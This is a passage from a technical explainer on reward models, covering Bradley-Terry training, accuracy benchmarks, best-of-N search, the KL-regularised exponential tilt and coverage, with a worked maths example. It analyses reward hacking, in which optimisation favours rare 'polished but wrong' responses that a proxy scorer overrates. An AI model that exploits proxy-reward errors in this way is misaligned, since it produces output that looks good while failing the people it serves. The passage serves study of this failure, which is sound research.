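# How reward model accuracy varies across possible responses, and how search exploits the errors

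## Responses, base models, reward models and search

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human judgements, so that responses people would think better should get higher scores, and use it where asking people would be too slow or expensive. It has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure adjusts the language model until its responses earn higher scores. In search, a program looks through many of the language model's responses for one with a high score, without changing the model.

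A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and its scores can be badly wrong on responses unlike those. Training and search both favour responses with high scores, whether or not those scores are correct. How much harm this does depends on which responses the reward model scores wrongly and how often the language model produces them.

### The response space and the base model

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, gives a vocabulary size of 128K. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists nine open models, seven of which have vocabularies of between 128,000 and 262,144 tokens.

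The response space is the set of all texts that a model could return to a given prompt. If the vocabulary has V tokens and a response has H of them, there are V^H possible responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes language models over this space. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pads shorter responses to full length with a dedicated token, so the same count includes them. With 128,000 tokens and a length of 100, which is about a paragraph of English, there are roughly 5 × 10^510 possible responses, far too many to score more than a tiny fraction of them.

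Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and a working language model almost never produces them. The base model is the language model whose responses someone searches or reweights, and mathematically it is a probability distribution over the response space. For a prompt x it gives every response y a probability, π_ref(y|x), and these probabilities add up to 1. (The "ref" stands for "reference", the usual name in the technical literature.) It may already have gone through instruction training or even RLHF, although many engineers keep the term "base model" for a model fresh from its first training on raw text. Because the model generates one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is a product:

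π_ref(y|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) × π_ref(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_H|x, y₁, …, y_H−1)

Products like this shrink quickly. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Any single long response is therefore rare, even a very typical one. The total probability of all responses of one kind, such as correct solutions to a maths problem, is usually more helpful.

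### Training a reward model on pairs

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so the training data usually consist of comparisons. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred the second answer. The record holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but no grade for either response alone.

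To turn such records into a scorer, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a small layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response together. They fit this number with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, it sets

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

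Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2.0 to a and 0.5 to b. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.82 that a person would choose a. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose a, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If the annotator chose b, it is −ln 0.18, about 1.70, and the next update lowers a's score relative to b's. Over many thousands of comparisons, training moves the scores toward the values that best predict people's choices.

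The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82% as 2.0 and 0.5, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise warns against reading a Bradley-Terry score as the probability that an answer is correct. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, training also doesn't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another.

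*The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes Bradley-Terry training as the dominant practice, but there are other ways to score a response. A generative reward model is a language model that is given instructions on how to judge and writes its verdict as text. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers report using one for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. For much of mathematics and programming, a checker or a set of tests can replace the learned reward model, though these usually measure only a narrow part of what makes a response good.

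### True reward, proxy reward and the gap between them

The true reward is the quality that someone cares about. Huang and colleagues give as examples the extent to which a response agrees with human preference or passes a proof checker or a suite of unit tests. The proxy reward is the score that the reward model returns in its place. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the learned signal "at best a proxy objective". To measure the gap between the two rewards, experimenters need a version of the true reward that they can compute many thousands of times. They often use a stronger scorer, called the gold reward, and treat its scores as the truth.

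Ranking accuracy, one of the two main measures of a reward model's quality, is the share of response pairs that the proxy reward puts in the same order as the true reward. Razin and colleagues define it relative to the distribution that supplies the pairs. A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's pairs can be quite different from its accuracy on pairs from the language model whose responses it will score.

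Benchmarks often use a stricter measure than accuracy on pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly matches one correct response with three wrong ones, across 1,865 prompts, and counts how often the correct response gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% on pairs. The best of the more than 100 reward models evaluated averaged 84.1. Both kinds of accuracy ignore the size of the gap between scores, so scoring the correct response 0.01 higher counts as much as scoring it 10 higher.

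Mean squared error takes the size of each error into account. Huang and colleagues define it as the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over responses that the base model generates. Both rewards must be on the same scale, and their analysis puts both between zero and a fixed maximum. Raw Bradley-Terry scores would need to be shifted and rescaled first. The average also weights each error by the base model's probability for that response. An error of 0.9 on a response with a probability of one in a million adds less than a millionth to the total. This weighting is reasonable for describing typical output, but the average can be low even when the errors on rare responses are large.

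### Best-of-N, KL divergence and the exponential tilt

Best-of-N is the simplest search. A program draws N responses independently from the base model, has the reward model score each one, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With N = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base model. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score or adding 10 to all of them would not change the choice. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques that use extra computation on each query. More samples give more chances of finding a good response, but Huang and colleagues prove that the result can get worse as N grows.

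KL divergence measures how far a new distribution π has moved from the base model. For each response, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms over responses from the new distribution:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If a procedure always returned the same response, and the base model gave that response a probability of 1 in 1,000, the KL divergence would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. At a probability of 1 in a million, it would be about 13.8 nats. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though engineers often call it one. In the order above, it is large when the new distribution concentrates on responses that the base model seldom produces.

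The exponential tilt answers a natural question: which distribution has the highest average proxy reward, after a charge of β for every nat of KL divergence from the base model? The answer is to multiply each base probability by an exponential of the score:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof, which in this notation goes as follows. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r = β ln(π_β/π_ref) + β ln Z. Put this in place of r in the quantity to maximise and, for any candidate distribution μ, the total comes to β ln Z − β KL(μ ‖ π_β). The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is zero when μ equals π_β and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the only optimum. With β = 0.5, a response that scores one point above another gains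 a factor of e², about 7.4, relative to it. A large β leaves the distribution close to the base model, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top scores. (Some papers, including this one, write β for the inverse, so that a larger β means a stronger tilt.)

The tilt can also work as a search. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates it by taking 8,192 base-model responses to each prompt and reweighting them according to their scores, without changing the base model.

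Reinforcement learning optimises the same penalised objective by changing the language model's weights. The program samples responses to training prompts, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, while the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. This computation happens before deployment. Afterwards, one sample per prompt is enough, and the changes carry over to prompts outside the training set. By contrast, best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and requires generating and scoring N responses for every new prompt.

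Best-of-N also draws every candidate from the base model, however large N is, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the model that generates the candidates. Later rounds can therefore involve responses that the original model would hardly ever have produced. The size of the score gaps also matters in reinforcement learning, but not in best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model is likely to produce, reinforcement learning makes very slow progress, even when the ranking is perfect. The tilt is therefore best thought of as an idealised version of what reinforcement learning aims at, which an actual training run may not reach.

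### A prompt with three kinds of response

Suppose a prompt asks for a worked solution to a maths problem, and the base model returns three kinds of response. Ordinary responses solve part of the problem. Good responses are correct and clear. A very small number are polished but wrong, with a tidy layout and a confident tone. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, and all responses of the same kind get the same scores.

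| Kind of response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Error (proxy − true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Polished but wrong | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.9 |

To find the ranking accuracy, draw two responses from the base model and keep the pair if they are of different kinds. The chance of drawing an ordinary and a good response is 2 × 0.9 × 0.099 = 0.1782. For an ordinary and a polished but wrong response it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0018, and for a good and a polished but wrong one it is 2 × 0.099 × 0.001 = 0.000198. The proxy reward orders ordinary and good responses correctly, and it gets every pair with a polished but wrong response backwards. Its accuracy is therefore 0.1782 / 0.180198, or 98.9%. (The definition in Razin and colleagues also counts a tie as correct when both rewards agree on it, so including pairs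 of the same kind would raise the figure to 99.8%.)

The mean squared error under the base model is 0.9 × 0² + 0.099 × 0.1² + 0.001 × 0.9² = 0.0018, and its square root is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Polished but wrong responses are a thousandth of the output and contribute 45% of the mean squared error, but the total is so small that few people would think to look for them.

Both figures would normally be considered excellent. Yet the polished but wrong responses get the highest proxy reward, 1.0, and have the lowest true reward. If an evaluator drew each combination of response kinds equally often, the same scores would rank only one pair in three correctly.

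## Where reward models are accurate and where they are not

The reward model in the maths example ranked common responses well but got one rare kind badly wrong. Real reward models are also more accurate on some responses than others, though the pattern is less clear-cut. Much of this variation arises because their training data cover only a small part of the space of possible responses.

### What the training data leave open

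The Bradley-Terry loss is computed only from responses in the training pairs. The reward model still returns a score for any other response, and that score depends on whichever features helped the model fit those pairs.

Suppose the preferred response in every training pair is correct and longer than the other. A network that scores correctness and a network that scores length would both fit these data perfectly. Only a pair in which the wrong answer is longer could distinguish them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference datasets can contain coincidences like this, such as a tendency for the longer response to win. The datasets are also usually small, which makes it easier for a reward model to overfit to quirks of style.

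A reward model can also give scores that are too extreme. Its last layer computes the score from the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text. If these numbers are unusually large, the score can be extreme even when the text has only a little of what the layer rewards. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* identifies excessive variation in the size of hidden states as the main reason that Bradley-Terry reward models do worse on unseen inputs.

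### Reward models that agree on test pairs and differ elsewhere

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether reward model training is underspecified. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes between 220 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, on each of three tasks. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

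The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on replies from an assistant, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The differences appeared when the reward models were used to choose responses. The researchers ran best-of-N with one reward model and had the others score the winner. Reward models built on the same pretrained copy scored the winner lower than the selecting model did, and those built on other copies scored it much lower. Some drop is inevitable, since the winner is the response the selecting model scored highest. But neither of the other two groups took part in the selection, so the gap between their scores suggests that reward models from the same pretrained copy share some of their errors. The gap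 remained in larger models. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different copies chose different winners more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant replies.

Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The researchers measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt from the language model every 2,000 training steps and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper from the same group, reports that best-of-N also favours responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

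Reward models can disagree even when they share the same pretraining. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble built on a frozen Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. The researchers trained only the final scoring layers, which had 20,480 parameters in total, and the ensemble members shared all other weights. Their scores still differed on the same responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The researchers attribute this to limited data and randomness in the optimisation.

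When two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one is wrong. But they can also agree and both be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues reproduce a long assistant reply that doesn't answer the question, yet all the reward models in the group rated it highly. The shared errors depended on the task. Language models tuned for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

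### Small average error, large regret

Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the proxy reward instead of the true one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a language model π, and let J_best and J_worst be the highest and lowest averages possible within a given KL divergence from the base model. Then

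Regret = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst)

Suppose the limit in the maths example is 7 nats. A search for the highest proxy reward can then return only polished but wrong responses, which takes about 6.9 nats and gives an average true reward of 0.1. Returning only good responses would take 2.3 nats and give 0.9. The regret is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1, the worst possible value, although the mean squared error was only 0.0018.

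A smaller average error wouldn't rule this out, because rare responses add little to it. A reward model with a mean squared error of 0.0001 could still give top scores to a group of worthless responses with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. Returning only those responses takes a KL divergence of about 9.2 nats. Each tenfold reduction in the error adds only 2.3 nats to the divergence at which complete failure becomes possible.

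If every proxy reward is within ε of the true reward, then selecting the response with the highest proxy reward gives a true reward at most 2ε below that of the best response. This is because the best response has a proxy reward at most ε below its true reward. The selected response has a proxy reward at least that high, and its true reward is at most ε below its proxy reward. However, nobody can check the largest error over 10^510 responses.

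*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives a guarantee from the squared error, but this error adds up the mistakes on all available responses with equal weight, however rarely a language model would produce them. The result also needs a margin condition, meaning that close contests between the best response and the runner-up must be rare. Under that condition,

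Share of prompts with a wrong choice ≤ c × (squared error)^(α/(3 − 2α))

Here c is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. The rarer close contests are, the larger α is. With α = 1/2 the exponent is 1/4, so the squared error has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to make the bound ten times smaller. An error that weights every option equally is easy to measure when there are few options, but not over all possible texts.

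These are worst cases. How close practice comes to them depends on whether reward models really do make large errors on rare responses.

### Rare answers, easy questions and varied samples

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, looked for such errors in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. Their main test set was MATH-500, which contains 500 high-school competition problems. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, generated the solutions. The researchers compared an outcome reward model, which scores the finished solution, with a process reward model, which scores its intermediate steps. The baseline was majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model.

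For each question, Li and colleagues took the wrong solution with the highest score and counted how often its final answer appeared among all the samples. For most questions, that answer was rare, appearing fewer than five times. They call this the inverse long-tail phenomenon. Their explanation is that the training pairs cover a narrow range of responses, so as the number of samples grows, more of the responses are unlike anything in those pairs, and a few of the wrong ones get very high scores.

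The count would often be low even if scores had nothing to do with frequency. Suppose 60 of 128 samples are wrong, 20 of them share one answer, and the other 40 all have different answers. A scorer that ranked the 60 wrong solutions at random would put one of those 40 first two times out of three. So the finding doesn't prove that a given rare wrong answer is more likely to get a high score than a given common one. Either way, the wrong solution most likely to beat the correct ones in a search usually has an answer that the base model seldom gives and that a majority vote would have discarded.

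The temperature experiments are better evidence that the reward model is at fault. Temperature controls how varied a language model's samples are. As Li and colleagues raised it, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily, while majority-voting accuracy and the share of questions with at least one correct sample hardly changed until the temperature passed about 0.9. Correct solutions were still available, but the reward models became worse at picking them out. The wrong answers also became more scattered, as the inverse long-tail explanation predicts.

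The researchers also grouped the questions by difficulty, according to how many of the base model's ten trial solutions to each question were correct. Questions in the easiest group had at least nine correct solutions, and those in the hardest had at most one. The table shows the share of MATH-500 questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, with 128 samples per question.

| Difficulty | Questions | Majority vote | Best-of-128, outcome reward model | Best-of-128, process reward model |
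|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

On the easiest questions, picking one of the 128 samples at random should be right about 90% of the time or more. The process reward model's choice was right 88.3% of the time, so using it was probably slightly worse than picking at random. On the hardest questions, majority voting almost has to fail because the base model rarely produces the correct answer, but both reward models helped considerably.

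This is probably in large part because wrong solutions are rare on easy questions, so a vote removes them, while best-of-N fails if even one of them gets the highest score. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with MATH-500's own difficulty labels, which don't depend on the base model. At the lowest difficulty level, voting was right 93% of the time, compared with 86% and 79% for the two reward models. At the highest, voting was right 37% of the time, compared with 38% and 46% for the reward models.

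The penalty on easy questions isn't always so large. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the process reward model did worse than voting only in the easiest group, by 1.4 points, and scored higher overall, 87.8% to 83.2%.

### Changes of wording and format

A reward model can also fail on a response that differs from a familiar one only in its wording. Wu and colleagues altered pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some alterations followed a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitated ordinary noise through paraphrases, typing errors or repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group was specific to a subject, such as shortening the variable names in a program. They applied most alterations equally to both responses in a pair, so even a change that made the style worse shouldn't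 have affected which response was better.

The researchers tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench, seven that return a number and three generative ones. Accuracy fell under the alterations in both groups and at all model sizes, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven models that return a number, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

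RewardBench's maths problems show how a benchmark can overstate accuracy. Every correct solution had its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong solution gave it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy dropped from above 95% to 73%. Correct solutions scored lower than before and wrong ones scored higher, so the format must have accounted for some of the original accuracy.

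How much this matters for search depends on the alteration. Few language models would put quotation marks around an answer or, as in one test, label each line of a correct program "bad". Paraphrases are much closer to what a base model might produce. For a reward model that the researchers trained, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 93.6% to 78.3% over all alterations, but paraphrasing alone lowered it by only 5.0 points. On safety prompts, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 11.8 points.

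Wu and colleagues then trained a second version with a penalty added whenever a response and its paraphrase got different scores. On ordinary chat, this version was less accurate on the original pairs, at 90.5%, but more accurate on the altered ones, at 82.6%. It was also more robust to alterations that had little in common with paraphrasing, which supports the idea that many errors occur on responses whose scores the training data don't constrain. On safety prompts, however, accuracy on the altered pairs fell slightly, from 75.3% to 73.1%, perhaps because the training data contained no safety-specific examples.

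### Subjects and kinds of request

Accuracy also varies with the subject. The reward model with the highest average on RewardBench 2 scored 98.4% on recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter "u". According to Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model working as a judge, had a lower average but did much better in mathematics, scoring 89.8% against 77.6%. Some of these strengths come from the model a reward model is built on. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is good at mathematics, beat others ten times their size on the mathematics questions.

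*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models separately on requests for help and on requests that check whether a model will do something harmful. The benchmark has over 18,000 pairs of responses, drawn from 14 language models and 49 kinds of situation. Eurus-RM-7b ranked 81.8% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but only 69.3% of the harmlessness pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did better on harmlessness, with 72.1% correct compared with 65.3% on helpfulness. GPT-4 supplied the labels and agreed with human annotators on only 75% to 78% of a sample, so small differences between reward models may mean little. The labels may also have favoured GPT-4o, a closely related model, which came first overall.

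Wen and colleagues measured reward model accuracy on responses from four language models, including the one whose responses they later searched. Accuracy on that model's own responses predicted the search results no better than accuracy on the others'. The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more. For best-of-N, accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response predicted the results best. For reinforcement learning, which pushes further towards high rewards, accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response was a better predictor.

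### What one accuracy figure predicts

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same data, each with a different share of the labels reversed. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold reward itself.

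Proxies with higher accuracy on RewardBench usually gave better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results, and they also differed in overoptimisation, the stage at which raising the proxy reward further lowers the true reward.

This wouldn't happen if errors were random noise. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution and the proxy adds independent normal noise with the same variance for every response. An accuracy of 75% would then mean that the noise has the same variance as the true reward, and a response with one more point of proxy reward would have half a point more true reward on average. Accuracy would fully determine how the two rewards relate. Wen and colleagues derive a relationship of this kind and find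 that actual reward models don't follow it closely. Their experiment may even make accuracy look more informative than it is, because they made the reward models differ by reversing labels at random, whereas errors in real preference data can be systematic.

Accuracy on one subject can also be a poor guide to performance on another. In the same experiments, best-of-N results on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths pairs, but only 0.24 with accuracy on programming pairs. Wen and colleagues also found that testing more responses per prompt improved the predictions, even with the same annotation budget.

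A newer benchmark by Zhou and colleagues includes tests in which the reward model must score one good response above every one of two or more worse responses. GPT-4o ranked 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but passed only 63.9% of these tests. Much of this drop is expected, because a model that ranks 81.5% of pairs correctly would get two independent pairs right only 66% of the time. Even so, the results of these tests predicted performance in best-of-N searches better than the pair results did.

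RewardBench 2 has four responses for most prompts, and it also changed the prompts. About 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. Leading reward models scored around 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from having more wrong answers to reject, so it doesn't measure overfitting to the old benchmark. A new category contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, reward models are also graded on whether the gap between their scores for correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

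Malik and colleagues measured how well RewardBench 2 predicts search results by running best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's average on the benchmark and its average on these tests was 0.87. This strong correlation suggests that the benchmark is useful for choosing among reward models of very different quality, but it doesn't show that the benchmark can separate the best few.

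The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a language model with 17 of the reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models, as long as the reward model and the language model came from the same family and had seen similar prompts. When they came from different families, even some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the language model.

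The best-of-N result also applies to a fairly small search of 16 candidates. A kind of response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in only about 1.6% of such searches. A reward model that always gave these responses the highest score would lose very little on this test, even if they were all wrong.

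## How the base model's probabilities decide which reward peaks matter

A reward peak is a response, or a group of similar responses, with an unusually high proxy reward. The maths example has one peak of good responses and another of polished but wrong responses with undeservedly high scores. Whether a search returns a good response or a wrong one depends on the peaks' scores and on how much probability the base model gives each peak.

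### How many samples it takes to find a peak

If a peak has total probability p under the base model, it takes 1/p samples on average to draw a response from it. The chance that N independent samples include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample has a small probability p of being a certain kind of response, the chance that N samples include at least one is about 63% when N = 1/p and 95% when N = 3/p. In the maths example, ten samples have a 65% chance of including a good response and a 1% chance of including a polished but wrong one. Finding a polished but wrong response takes about 1,000 samples on average.

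*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates base models by averaging 1/p over prompts, where p is the total probability of the best possible responses to a prompt and 1/p is the expected number of samples needed to draw one of them. Hard prompts dominate the average. If p is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, the average is 501, although half the prompts need only two samples. When the scores are correct, the chance that best-of-N misses the best responses is at most this average divided by N. The same calculation applies to a peak whose score is too high, with p as the total probability of the responses in that peak.

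Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so polished but wrong responses would win just as often if they outscored good ones by 0.01 instead of the actual 0.2.

### When a rarer peak overtakes a commoner one

Under the exponential tilt, the size of the lead does matter. Take two peaks, a and b, with base probabilities p_a and p_b and proxy rewards r_a and r_b. In the ratio of their tilted probabilities, the normalising constant Z cancels:

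π_β(a) / π_β(b) = (p_a / p_b) × exp((r_a − r_b)/β)

If a is the rarer peak, it overtakes b when

(r_a − r_b)/β > ln(p_b / p_a)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this probability ratio grows exponentially with the gap between the two responses' scores, so a weak KL penalty can leave nearly all the probability on one kind of response. They also show that if two responses have equal scores, their ratio stays the same as in the base model, however small β is.

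Physicists call the tilt the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026), and β corresponds to temperature.

In the maths example, polished but wrong responses score 0.2 higher than good ones, but good ones are 99 times as common under the base model. Wrong responses therefore become more likely than good ones in the tilted distribution when β falls below 0.2/ln 99, or about 0.0435. The table shows how the tilted distribution changes as β decreases.

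| β | Ordinary | Good | Polished but wrong | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.440 | 0.449 |
| 0.2 | 54.5% | 44.3% | 1.2% | 0.584 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 13.4% | 80.6% | 6.0% | 0.758 | 0.785 |
| 0.0435 | 0.05% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 0.04 | 0.02% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.920 | 0.420 |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.999 | 0.104 |

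The average proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward is highest, at about 0.794, when β is near 0.087. By then the wrong kind of response has about 8% of the probability, but the tilt still moves enough probability from ordinary to good responses to make up for it. Below a β of about 0.041, the result is worse than an ordinary sample from the base model.

Rarity protects only weakly against the tilt, because the rule uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. If polished but wrong responses were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, they would still overtake good ones at a β of about 0.017. Best-of-N, by contrast, would need a thousand times as many samples to find them.

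These figures are for the exact tilt. A program that reweights a finite set of samples can't give any weight to a peak the samples missed. With 8,192 samples, there is less than a 1% chance of drawing a response whose probability is one in a million. Rejection sampling, another way to sample from the tilt, draws responses from the base model and keeps each one with a probability that grows with its score. Huang and colleagues point out that the number of draws it needs can grow as exp(R/β), where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.04, this is about 70 billion. In a search that leaves the model unchanged, an undeserved peak therefore does harm only if it is high enough to win and the search is large enough to find it.

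GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio to make a model's good answers more varied. They raise the scores of rare high-scoring responses until the tilt makes them as probable as a common one. This works well if the scores are right, but it removes any protection the base model gave against rare mistakes. In the maths example with β = 0.1, this method would raise the share of polished but wrong responses from 6% to 46%.

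### Coverage and the limit it sets

A search also depends on the base model for its good results. Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to the responses that a better policy would choose. (A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to responses, such as a language model.) Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient. For a better policy π*, this is the average, over responses drawn from π*, of the response's probability under π* divided by its probability under the base model:

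C = Σ π*(y|x) × π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If π* is the base model itself, C is 1. If π* returns only the good responses in the maths example, in the same relative proportions as the base model, every ratio is 1/0.099 and C is about 10.1. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the same ratios, so it is much less sensitive to a few very large ones.

Huang and colleagues prove that poor coverage and reward error together limit every possible search. Here regret is simply the average true reward of π* minus that of the search, without the rescaling used earlier. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which

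Regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

The result holds for any prompt and base model, and for any C between 16 and the largest coefficient that a policy can have with that base model. If the mean squared error is 0.0018, as in the maths example, and C is 100, the bound is 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the bound would require dividing either C or the mean squared error by four.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Take two separate groups of responses, each with probability 1/C, and a reward model that gives every response the same score. Suppose one group is better than everything else by an amount δ. The reward model is wrong only on that group, so its mean squared error is δ²/C, and δ equals √(C × mean squared error). The samples and scores don't reveal which group is better. Any algorithm chooses at least one of the two groups no more than half the time, and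 if that is the better group, the regret is at least δ/2.

This bound describes the worst case, and real problems can be much easier. In the maths example, the policy that returns only good responses has a C of 10.1, which is below the range the theorem covers. But the bound does mean that a low mean squared error alone cannot guarantee a good result, even with unlimited samples. One of Huang and colleagues' algorithms matches the bound up to a constant factor, while best-of-N in general does not.

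Best-of-N has a better guarantee under uniform coverage, which uses the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) instead of the average. The largest ratio can be much larger than the average. Suppose π* returns good responses 99.9% of the time and, in the remaining 0.1%, an unusual proof to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. The average coefficient is about 11, hardly more than before, but the largest ratio is 1,000. If π* is the base model restricted to correct answers, every ratio is the same and the two measures agree. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why best-of-N did nearly as well as their own algorithm in many of their tests, which graded answers only as right or wrong.

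In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a finer measure called the coverage profile, which is the share of π*'s responses for which the ratio is at least N. In the unusual proof example, the profile at N = 100 is 0.1%, because the ratio is below 100 for every other response. They prove that when the scores are correct, a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. They also trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that coverage sometimes got worse while KL divergence from the training distribution kept improving. For large N, the coverage profile predicted whether at least one of N samples would be correct better than KL divergence did.

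### Training favours responses that are already likely

So far the base model has stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities during training, and a response's current probability affects how fast that probability can rise.

The effect is easiest to see in a toy model with only a few possible responses. Each has an adjustable number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. At each step, training changes the logit of response y in proportion to

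π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

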